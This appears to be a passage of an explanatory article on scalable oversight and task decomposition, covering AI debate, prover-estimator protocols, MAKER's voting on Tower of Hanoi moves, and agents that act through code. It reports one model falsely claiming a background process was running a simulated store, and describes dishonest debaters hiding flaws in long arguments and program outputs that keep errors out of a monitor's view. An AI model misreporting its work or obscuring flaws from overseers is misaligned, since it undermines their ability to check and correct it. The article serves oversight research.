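Canada's Phoenix pay system went live without being tested as a whole. It replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 government employees, and it failed to pay tens of thousands of them correctly and on time. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada, in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), found that the responsible department hadn't fully tested the system and had cancelled its only pilot. It recommended that managers of such projects understand "the cumulative effect of all changes". The department, Public Services and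 Procurement Canada, later wrote in its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* that nobody had run thorough end-to-end tests with real, complex pay scenarios, so faults in the design and in how the workflows fitted together went unnoticed. Phoenix only partly illustrates how correct-looking steps can add up to a wrong result, because its executives also went ahead despite warnings about problems they knew of.

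### One flaw that nobody can locate

The fault in the payroll case is easy to find once someone looks for it, but with some arguments, everyone can know that a step is wrong and still not be able to find it.

This problem came up in research on debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One splits its case into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim to challenge, and they continue with that subclaim until they reach one simple enough to judge. The judge follows a single path through an argument that may be far too large to read. The method only works if the challenger can tell which path leads to the flaw.

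In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has assumed so many false things that almost any answer follows. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

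Factoring gives a cleaner example. A fast test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime without finding its factors, and for some such numbers no known method can find the factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges. Each subclaim is that one range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one subclaim is false. Both debaters know this, but neither can tell which one.

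If the smaller prime is equally likely to be in any of the ranges, every subclaim is 99% likely to be true. The conclusion is certainly false. In general, if step $i$ of an $n$-step argument is right with probability $p_i$, then

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Big)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{all steps right})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

For 100 steps at 99%, this allows anything from 0 to 99%. The answer depends on how the errors go together.

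| How the errors occur | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Each step can fail independently of the others | 37% |
| Exactly one step is wrong | 0% |
| Either every step is wrong or none is | 99% |

Even if errors in different steps are independent, an overseer who wants to be 99% sure of the conclusion needs each step to have about a 99.99% chance of being right. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% sure of individual claims for the honest side to win, and thought this was probably too much to expect.

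Spot checks don't help much. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, checking ten steps at random finds it 10% of the time. Suppose an overseer initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw. After checking 50 steps without finding an error, the chance of a flaw is still one in three.

Barnes and Christiano point out that the factoring example is easier than most, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than finding factors. In the physics debates they saw no such way to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. They concluded that overseers can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument isn't too large or because it would fail only if many steps were wrong. They believe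 many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A prover answers the question and splits its answer into $q$ subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. After $d$ levels, a person judges what is left.

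If the estimator gave probability $\hat p$ and the outcome is $z$ (1 for true, 0 for false), the prover's reward is proportional to

$$a\,(z-\hat p),$$

where $a$ is $+1$ for "too low" and $-1$ for "too high". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, $z$ comes from the human judge. In earlier rounds it comes from the estimator's own probabilities one level down, so the prover can also profit when the estimator contradicts itself.

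Take the 100 ranges again, with a single round. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 99%. The prover picks one and says "too low". It gains 0.01 if the subclaim is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average it gains

$$0.99\times0.01-0.01\times0.99=0.$$

Saying "too high" also averages zero. The prover therefore earns nothing by obfuscating, although the estimator has no idea where the flaw is.

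The main theorem has two parts. If a truthful prover can answer every subclaim, and its way of splitting the problem is stable in a sense explained below, then its expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

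where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Together these mean that a prover does best by answering correctly on almost all questions, provided that the estimator always learns to respond well to whatever the prover does.

A split is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ probability of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an $\varepsilon$ probability of being wrong. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on whether most studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho=4$. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, $\rho=100$, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 100% chance of being wrong.

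A false argument doesn't benefit from being unstable, because the estimator can still answer it. But a truthful prover who knows only an unstable way to split the problem may also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to require stable arguments where each step rests on imprecise human judgment. They suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, where the result depends on every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

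The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on a particular one. The estimator's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for 10 subclaims and infeasible for 100, so a large problem needs several levels of small splits. The theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but the proof constructs it using the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it some other way. The original preprint had an error in the main theorem, which three later co-authors corrected with a new definition of stability.

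In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post that introduced the protocol, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An overseer could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original difficulty was accepting long, honest arguments while rejecting the dishonest ones that look like them, and Barnes doesn't think the protocol does this for the 2020 examples. The theorem supports that reading, because it doesn't cover true arguments that need all of their many steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they haven't settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

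### What sensitivity costs

A follow-up puts a price on instability. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol in which one debater splits a claim and states an answer to each part. The opponent can show that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, favouring the parts that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues there. If the original claim is false, each run exposes it with probability at least

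$$\rho^{-d}.$$

This holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

Suppose a conclusion depends on a majority of 99 studies, each study depends on a majority of 99 findings, and two-thirds at each level are said to be favourable. There are 9,801 findings in total. With $\rho=4$ and two levels, one run has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing a false conclusion, so 47 runs give at least a 95% chance. If only 50 of the 99 studies were said to support the conclusion, the opponent would have to check all 50, because a single error could overturn the majority.

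Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only through questions and answers. For a chain of 100 separate steps, a checker must check at least 90 to be wrong at most 5% of the time. Splitting the chain into ten groups of ten doesn't help, because there are still $10^2 = 100$ steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) offers an alternative with a single prover and no opponent. But according to Li and colleagues, it needs either a similar kind of robustness or an algebraic structure in the judgments, which human opinions are unlikely to have.

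These results are about ideal players. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover barely changed, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can learn, and think that more scale alone wouldn't fix it. Whether scale would help is hard to tell from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the transcript they print, the estimator's guesses were close to 50% even though it had access to the passage, so these models may have been too weak for the task. The experiment also used shallow debates with no deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test whether the protocol can handle obfuscation.

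### Judging something large again

In practice, overseers can add a check on the combination, but each way of doing so makes them judge some larger unit again.

One way is to check the plan before its parts, by asking whether the conclusion would follow if every part were correct. Barnes and Christiano added this question to their debates because debaters were making claims that were each true but misleading together. In the payroll job, someone reviewing the plan might ask what happens to people who change departments between Tuesday and Wednesday, and tell the company to postpone such moves until the copying finishes. The overseer has to understand the design of the whole job, though a plan is usually much shorter than the work. This check can't find a flaw within a part. For example, the plan to search 100 ranges for a factor would pass even if one of the searches were flawed, because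 the ranges cover every possibility.

A flawed plan can also look sound because a word changes meaning between parts. To prevent this in AI debates, Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient.

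When work is summarized at several levels, as in the book summaries OpenAI's model wrote, the large unit is the top summary, which the overseer has to accept as an account of the whole job. It can reveal a fault in the combination only if the lower summaries include the information that fault depends on. "Sales: 140 records copied, 140 correct" is true but doesn't help the overseer find the missing four, whereas a list of employee numbers would expose them. The lower summaries also need to include any uncertainty. If the summaries of the factoring argument give probabilities, each range is 99% likely to contain no factor, each group of ten ranges is 90% likely to contain none, and the whole is 0% likely to contain none. If the summaries at each level contain only the word "checked", that uncertainty is lost at the first level.

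The overseer can also review the full record at the end, though this is the largest unit to check. A critic can make the review easier. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged a stronger model's complete answers to programming problems and grid puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. Nearly all the gain came from the first critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critique to read. These answers were far shorter than the record of a long agent run, so the size of the gain may not be the same for such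 records.

A critic is most useful when an error in the overall result has a short proof. To show that the payroll migration failed, the critic only has to name one missing employee, whom the overseer can look up. In the factoring argument, the short proof would be the factor, which the critic can't find either.

When no critic can point to the flaw, the remaining option is to check every step. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone who can afford this might as well have the debaters write out their whole arguments and run an automatic checker over them. The checker would need to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, it will raise on average about one false alarm per 100-step argument, whether the argument is sound or has one flawed step. People then have to judge the flagged steps, and they still need a separate test for faults that aren't in any step, such as the missing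 employees.

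## What smaller steps cost in accuracy, money and time

If each step of a 100-step job has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the whole job has only a 37% chance of being right ($0.99^{100}$). Dividing the job among 100 agents that take one step each doesn't improve those odds by itself, and it adds 99 handovers. Smaller steps improve accuracy only if something catches errors between steps, or if the agent works more reliably on a short piece than on a long one.

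### How errors accumulate

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same calculation to find the longest job that an agent with accuracy $p$ per step can complete with probability $s$:

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 69-step job half the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes a 693-step job half the time. The two agents score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second can do jobs ten times as long with the same success rate.

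Real agents can do better or worse than this formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn. When it answered without reasoning first, fewer than half of its runs were error-free after 15 turns. The error rate rose over the task, partly because the model saw its own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, later answers got worse, even in much larger models. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem.

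A rising error rate gives designers a reason to divide a job even without a checker. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) bounds the chance of $d$ correct reasoning steps by

$$\exp\left(-\epsilon_0 d-\frac{\gamma d^2}{2L}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start and $\gamma/L$ is how much it rises with each step. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points a step, and treat the bound as exact. One run of 100 steps then succeeds 55% of the time. Four fresh runs of 25 steps each all succeed 80% of the time, if nothing gets lost between them. Restarting can't raise this above about 90%, because the starting error rate still applies to every step.

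The formula is too pessimistic when an agent can recover from mistakes. In *StoreBench* (2026), seven recent models each ran a simulated online store for 365 days, with twelve operations a day. Four of them scored between 0.966 and 0.976, and six of the seven scored higher than they had on short tasks. The year-long runs used a different scaffold, so the gain doesn't show that longer jobs are easier. But an agent that couldn't recover from its first error would have had almost no chance of completing about 4,400 operations. The exception was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which claimed in four of its nine attempts that a background process was running the store, and then waited.

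### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme test of small steps, in which MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab, plays the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Models that had to write out the whole solution at once started to fail at around six disks.

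MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, since both are signs of confused reasoning. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other, then passes the new position to the next call.

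Suppose a call is right with probability $p$, above one half, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each call makes $m$ moves and the job has $s$ moves, there are $s/m$ votes to win, so the whole job succeeds with probability

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s/m}.$$

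Each extra vote of margin makes a wrong decision far less likely. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a margin of two gives a 35% chance of a perfect million-move solution, and a margin of three gives 99.9%. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the job's length.

The cost depends heavily on how many moves each call makes. If generating one move costs $c$, the whole job costs about

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

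The factor $p^{-(m-1)}$ appears because the system compares whole answers. At 99% accuracy, an answer of 1,000 moves contains ten errors on average. The system counts two answers with different errors as votes for different answers, even if they agree on 980 moves, so nearly all the votes are wasted. This is what the formula gives for the 20-disk puzzle at $p=0.99$, with a 95% chance of a perfect solution.

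| Moves per call | Margin needed | $p^{-(m-1)}$ | Total cost, in single moves generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.3 million |
| 100 | 3 | 2.7 | 8.7 million |
| 1,000 | 3 | 22,900 | 74 billion |

Going from one move per call to 100 only doubles the cost. The cost explodes at still larger step sizes, more because of this way of voting than because of large steps in general. A checker that could find the first wrong move and keep everything before it would waste far less.

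The formula also assumes that a call for 100 moves costs 100 times as much as a call for one, which ignores the cost of the instructions the model reads on every call. If reading them costs ten times as much as writing a move, the cheapest size at $p=0.99$ is about 27 moves per call, which costs less than a sixth as much as making one move per call. This estimate assumes that accuracy per move stays the same in longer answers.

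For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, with one move per call and a margin of three. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They had first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves and calculated what the full run would cost. o3-mini made fewer errors and gpt-4.1-nano cost less per token, but gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest of the commercial models once they included the votes each would need.

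The result depends on conditions that few real jobs meet. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided that one move was one step. Each move had a single correct answer under that strategy, so a program could count votes by exact matching. Errors also had to be nearly independent, because voting can't correct a mistake that most calls share. In a preliminary test of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two separate runs. This is weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in 1,000, two independent runs would average only 0.01 shared errors across the 10,000 moves.

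Without the strict filter, the first two votes in the full run were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and discarding long or badly formatted replies removed some of the shared errors. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on a puzzle where errors are less independent. In Checkers Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue pieces in a single row must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. Models usually did better when they made each move in a separate call than when they wrote out the whole solution. But a few moves were much harder than the rest, mostly because the model miscounted a long block of identical pieces when it wrote the new position.

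Voting lowers accuracy on moves where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a call is right 45% of the time and the other calls all give the same wrong answer, the right answer has a 35% chance of winning when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and a 12% chance when it needs a lead of ten. GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces of each colour by voting on separate moves, though it solved the version with 16 pieces 96% of the time. Which moves are hard depends on the exact position and the model, so a different model might have solved the 15-piece version.

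A larger step improved accuracy at the hardest point in the 15-piece puzzle. GPT-5.2 chose the next move there correctly only half the time, but got it right every time when it started two moves earlier and wrote out several moves in a row. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, uses this effect. It votes on single moves while the votes are unanimous. When they aren't, it generates eight moves at a time from the current position and the one before, discards continuations that contradict the moves already made, and counts the choices for the disputed move in the rest. This solved the 15-piece puzzle in every run and the 17-piece puzzle in 80% of runs, where voting on single moves had failed completely.

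LEAD also used many more tokens. For the 255 moves of the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 used about 440,000 tokens with one call per move, 1.4 million with voting and 7.8 million with LEAD. The 17-piece puzzle took 44 million tokens, about 135,000 per move.

### The best length for a chain of thought

Separate calls are an extreme form of small steps, but the same trade-off arises inside a single chain of thought. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, describe it with a simple model. A problem contains $T$ operations, such as additions, and the model solves it in $N$ steps of $T/N$ operations each. At every step it can choose the wrong thing to do next, with probability $\sigma$, or get the answer to that step wrong, with a probability $e$ that grows with the size of the step. Up to a constant, its accuracy is

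$$A(N)=\big[(1-\sigma)\,(1-e(T/N))\big]^N.$$

Accuracy suffers when a problem is split into too few steps, because each one is too hard, and when it is split into too many, because the model has too many chances to choose the wrong next step. Wu and colleagues prove that accuracy rises and then falls as the number of steps, $N$, grows, and that the best $N$ is larger for harder problems and smaller for more capable models.

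The table gives an example with invented error rates. The problem has 24 additions, $\sigma$ is 1%, and a step of $t$ additions goes wrong with probability $0.001t^2$ for the weaker model and a quarter of that for the stronger one.

| Steps | Additions per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 77% | 78% |
| 12 | 2 | 84% | 88% |
| 8 | 3 | **86%** | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | **93%** |
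| 1 | 24 | 42% | 85% |

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They had four sizes of Qwen2.5 write 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard mathematics problems. The most accurate length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. The largest model's longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than those of the best length.

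Step size may not explain all of that gap. Models tend to write more when their reasoning goes wrong, so length can be a symptom of an error instead of its cause. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that choosing the shortest of several chains for the same question raised accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over choosing at random. The same caution applies to that result.

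Wu and colleagues trained small models on sums and told them how many additions to do per step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 68% with one addition per step, 89% with two and 96% with about five. Harder problems needed both more steps and larger steps.

Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts from theory that the best length falls as models become more capable. It found no single best length for competition problems of mixed difficulty, and no clear best length for the hardest problems. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, making one move per call generally worked better, but GPT-5.2 did better on the longer puzzles when it could choose how many moves to make in each call.

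This trend makes oversight harder. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, but training for correct answers can push models towards shorter ones. When Wu and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct sums, it went from writing solutions of mixed lengths to writing five-step solutions. A larger Qwen model also wrote less as training improved its programming. Developers who want a strong model to use smaller, readable steps may therefore have to accept lower accuracy, whereas such steps would make a weak model more accurate.

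### How much fits in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn, by giving it longer and longer lists of words until its accuracy fell below 80%. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's error rate would have been about one in 10,000 additions.

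A further test kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many came in each turn. No turn size was best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with the smallest and largest turns and badly with those in between.

A count of 2,176 additions is weak evidence about other kinds of step. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models complete arithmetic procedures in a single prompt. The procedures included multiplication and division as well as addition, and some steps used results from several steps earlier. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. Many failures were missing answers or unfinished procedures rather than arithmetic errors. Most of the models were small, but the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, also fell, by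 more than 55 percentage points.

A modest model can do exact work over many turns. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into a 32-character code. This takes 196 tool calls, and the model has to copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. On one provider's servers, it got the code right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer. Another 71 sessions there never produced an answer, though some were development runs the researchers stopped.

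Dividing an assignment can still help current agents. *ChainWorld* (2026) joined separate desktop tasks into chains and gave them to agents either all at once or one at a time, with the same total interaction budget. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 completed more chains when the tasks came one at a time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. No agent completed more than 31% of the chains. Part of the advantage may come from how the agents could spread their budget over the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing less at once.

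### What each boundary costs

Every boundary between steps costs something even when the step before it was perfect. The most obvious cost is reading the same text again. If an agent makes $n$ calls, starts with $B$ tokens of instructions and adds $a$ tokens to its history each time, it reads

$$nB+\frac{a\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 196 calls, 3,000 tokens of instructions and 300 new tokens per call, that is 6.3 million tokens. If the agent did four operations per call and wrote the same amount in all, it would read 1.6 million. Caching lowers the price, because the provider can store the part of the text that hasn't changed, as Pai and Xian's did. Starting each call afresh, as MAKER does, avoids the growing history and leaves only the $nB$.

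Steps that depend on each other also have to run in sequence. MAKER can collect the votes for one move in parallel, but it needs the resulting position before it can start the next. If each round took two seconds, just over a million moves would take about 24 days. Desktop agents face the same delay. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that an agent that groups its actions takes about 103 turns per task, while less successful agents that take one action at a time use 250 to 325.

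Information can also be lost between steps, as it was when question decomposition left out facts that later calls needed. MAKER avoids this because each call needs only the positions of the disks and the previous move. Most jobs can't be described so compactly. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning between tool calls, success collapsed, even though the record still contained every number the model needed. Moving the same text from the model's reasoning channel into its ordinary messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

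*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes a test for what a summary must keep when an agent shortens its history. The model should be as likely to produce any given continuation from the summary as from the text it replaces. This is a sensible standard for keeping the agent on course, but an overseer may need more. A summary could pass the test and still omit why the agent rejected an alternative, if that reason no longer affects what the agent does next.

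As with the repeated prompt, smaller steps make human reviewers repeat work, because they have to recall where the job stands before they can judge the next piece. Suppose a reviewer of the 80 payroll actions spends 30 seconds recalling this and 30 seconds checking each action. The review takes 80 minutes, half of it spent on recall. Reviewing four actions at a time would cut the total to 50 minutes, if checking four together takes no longer than checking them separately. At ten seconds a move, a person would need over 2,900 hours to review MAKER's solution, so steps that small are practical only with an automatic check.

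### Known procedures and unknown ones

MAKER shows that small steps can make a known procedure reliable. But if people know a procedure exactly, they can often write a program for it. A few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi, and Pushkin and Abbé note that models that fail to write out all the moves of such puzzles can write a program that does. Converting 1,200 monthly salaries to annual ones is also a job for a program, which an overseer can read once.

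Separate model calls make more sense when the procedure is clear but the steps take judgment, such as reading 1,200 employment letters to find each person's notice period. Exact matching is harder for these answers, because "three months" and "a quarter's notice" mean the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to decide which answers match, but that model can also fail.

In other tasks, most of the effort goes into finding the right way to divide the work. Someone looking for the cause of a software fault, or for a proof of a new theorem, can't list the steps in advance because each result changes what to try next. Multiplying the accuracies of the steps doesn't give the chance that such a search will succeed. A mathematician can follow 99 false leads and still succeed with the hundredth, as long as there is a reliable way to recognise a correct proof. If a proof checker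 tests the final result, earlier errors waste effort but don't spoil that result, so there is less reason to make the search proceed in small steps.

Meyerson and colleagues began work on dividing tasks automatically. In a more general version of MAKER, some calls split a task in two, others vote on which split to use, and others solve the smallest parts. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, a task people already know how to divide well. They say it is an open question whether there are important problems that no system can divide at a reasonable cost.

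Whether people or a model divides the work also affects their case for safety. Their argument, much like the one for factored cognition, is that a call with a narrow task and little context is easier to audit and confine. They didn't test this, and it is most plausible when people divide the work. If a model does, the calls near the top need most of the job in context, and their outputs determine what all the other calls are asked to do.

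## What agents gain and lose by taking larger actions

MAKER returned to the model after every move. Most agents do more than that between model calls, and the scaffold largely determines how much more. The size of an action is the amount of work that happens before the model reads the next result. If the payroll agent's only tool compares one record with its original, the agent needs 1,200 actions to check every employee, but if it also has a tool that runs programs, it can check them all in one action.

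The agent could check the bank details it has copied in actions of four sizes.

| Size of action | What the model reads next | Where an overseer can most easily step in |
|---|---|---|
| One tool call | One record and its original | Before each comparison |
| A program with many calls | Whatever the program prints, such as a list of mismatches | Before the program starts |
| A subtask given to another agent | The other agent's report | Before the handover |
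| A whole plan, including the check | The outcome of the migration | Before the plan starts |

Suppose a model makes 1,200 comparisons, one per turn, with 3,000 tokens of instructions and 200 new tokens per comparison. By the rereading formula in the previous section, it reads about 147 million tokens, before any discount for cached text. A program can make the same comparisons in one turn, and the model reads only the mismatches.

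An agent can't react to anything until its action ends. Suppose each operation has a 1% chance of turning up a surprise that the agent should consider before continuing, such as a table with an unexpected column. A program of 10 operations then has a 90% chance of finishing without a surprise, and a program of 80 has a 45% chance. If there is a surprise, the agent can correct and rerun a program that only reads data, but a program that writes data may leave the database half changed.

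### Code instead of single calls

In the usual format, a model requests a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. CodeAct, an early alternative, has the model write short Python programs that can call several tools, pass results from one to the next, and repeat a call for every item on a list. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared CodeAct with JSON and a plain-text format, testing 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, with a limit of ten turns per task.

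The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with plain text and 52.4% with JSON. It took 5.5 turns on average with Python and more than 7.5 with either of the other formats. Python gave the best or joint-best success rate for 12 of the 17 models, though the weakest models failed nearly all the tasks in every format.

The benefit seems to come from combining calls, not from writing them in Python. On a separate test where each task needed only one call, the same GPT-4 model did better with JSON (82.7%) than with Python (76.7%). The ten-turn limit probably also widened the gap on the longer tasks, since an agent that makes one call per turn is more likely to run out of turns.

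In November 2025, Anthropic described a similar approach for agents that connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its example is an agent that attaches the transcript of a two-hour meeting to a customer record. With direct calls, the whole transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. If the agent writes code instead, the program moves the transcript and the model never reads it. In another case Anthropic gives, usage fell 98.7%, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Anthropic attributes this reduction to loading only the tool descriptions the task needs, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of larger actions.

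The same month, Anthropic introduced programmatic tool calling, which lets Claude call tools from a program it has written. The company's spreadsheet assistant uses it to edit sheets with thousands of rows. Anthropic reports in its documentation that, on two tests of web research, adding the feature to basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and cut input tokens by 24%.

Independent results are more mixed. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with JSON calls on 309 tasks from a standard test. Programs did at least as well for 11 of 14 models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points. But three older or smaller OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points, mostly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their programs. Those losses made the average slightly lower with programs (77.0%) than with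 JSON calls (78.6%).

Programs were most useful when a task needed very many calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call on tasks of up to 70 calls but failed completely at 100, while with a program it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 either way. Programs became cheaper than JSON at about 26 calls. On chains, where one call depends on another, Patel and colleagues report an 18.8-point advantage for programs at 12 calls or more. Across all chain lengths, though, programs did better than JSON for six models and worse for seven.

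The tools in this experiment were stand-ins that only repeated their inputs, so when one call needed the result of another, the model had to work out that result itself and write it into the program. The experiment therefore tests how well models write calls, not how they cope with unexpected results.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on real programming work, with 93 computing tasks and 100 bug fixes. The agents had either their normal tools, mainly a command line, or a single tool that runs code. The choice of tools changed success rates by less than three percentage points in every comparison, but it changed costs much more.

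| Agent and task | Cost with the code tool only, against the cheapest alternative |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, computing | 24.6% lower |
| Codex, computing | 6.7% lower (could be chance) |
| Claude Code, bug fixes | 14.4% higher (could be chance) |
| Codex, bug fixes | 19.9% lower |

Claude Code had to write a script for every file change instead of making a simple edit with its normal tools, and it produced 40% more text on the bug fixes. Most of the extra cost came from bugs that at least some runs failed to fix. Codex saved money on the bug fixes by combining several operations in one program and limiting how much text came back.

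### What stays inside the program

When an agent calls tools one at a time, every result enters the model's context, along with anything the model writes about it. When the agent runs a program instead, the intermediate results stay in the program's environment, and only what the program prints or returns enters the context. An overseer reading the transcript can't see the intermediate results or any reasoning about them, because the model never received them.

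Suppose the payroll agent writes a program that converts the 1,200 salaries, skips any record that causes an error, and prints "conversion finished". Four records cause errors because someone typed "see contract" in the salary field. If the agent had converted each salary with a separate call, the model would have received four error messages, and its chain of thought would probably have included them. The program's output leaves the errors out, so neither the model nor a monitor that reads its reasoning has any sign that four salaries are missing.

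Codex lost some detail in this way during the bug fixes. The longest 1% of results were at least about 40,000 characters long with its normal tools, but at least about 17,000 with the code tool, because the agent's programs trimmed their own output. The trimming saved money but left the removed text out of the transcript.

Logging can restore much of this. In Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the program pauses at each tool call until the developer's application supplies the result. The application can record every call, or refuse one, even though the model sees only the final output. In the payroll case, a log of failed writes would show the four missing salaries.

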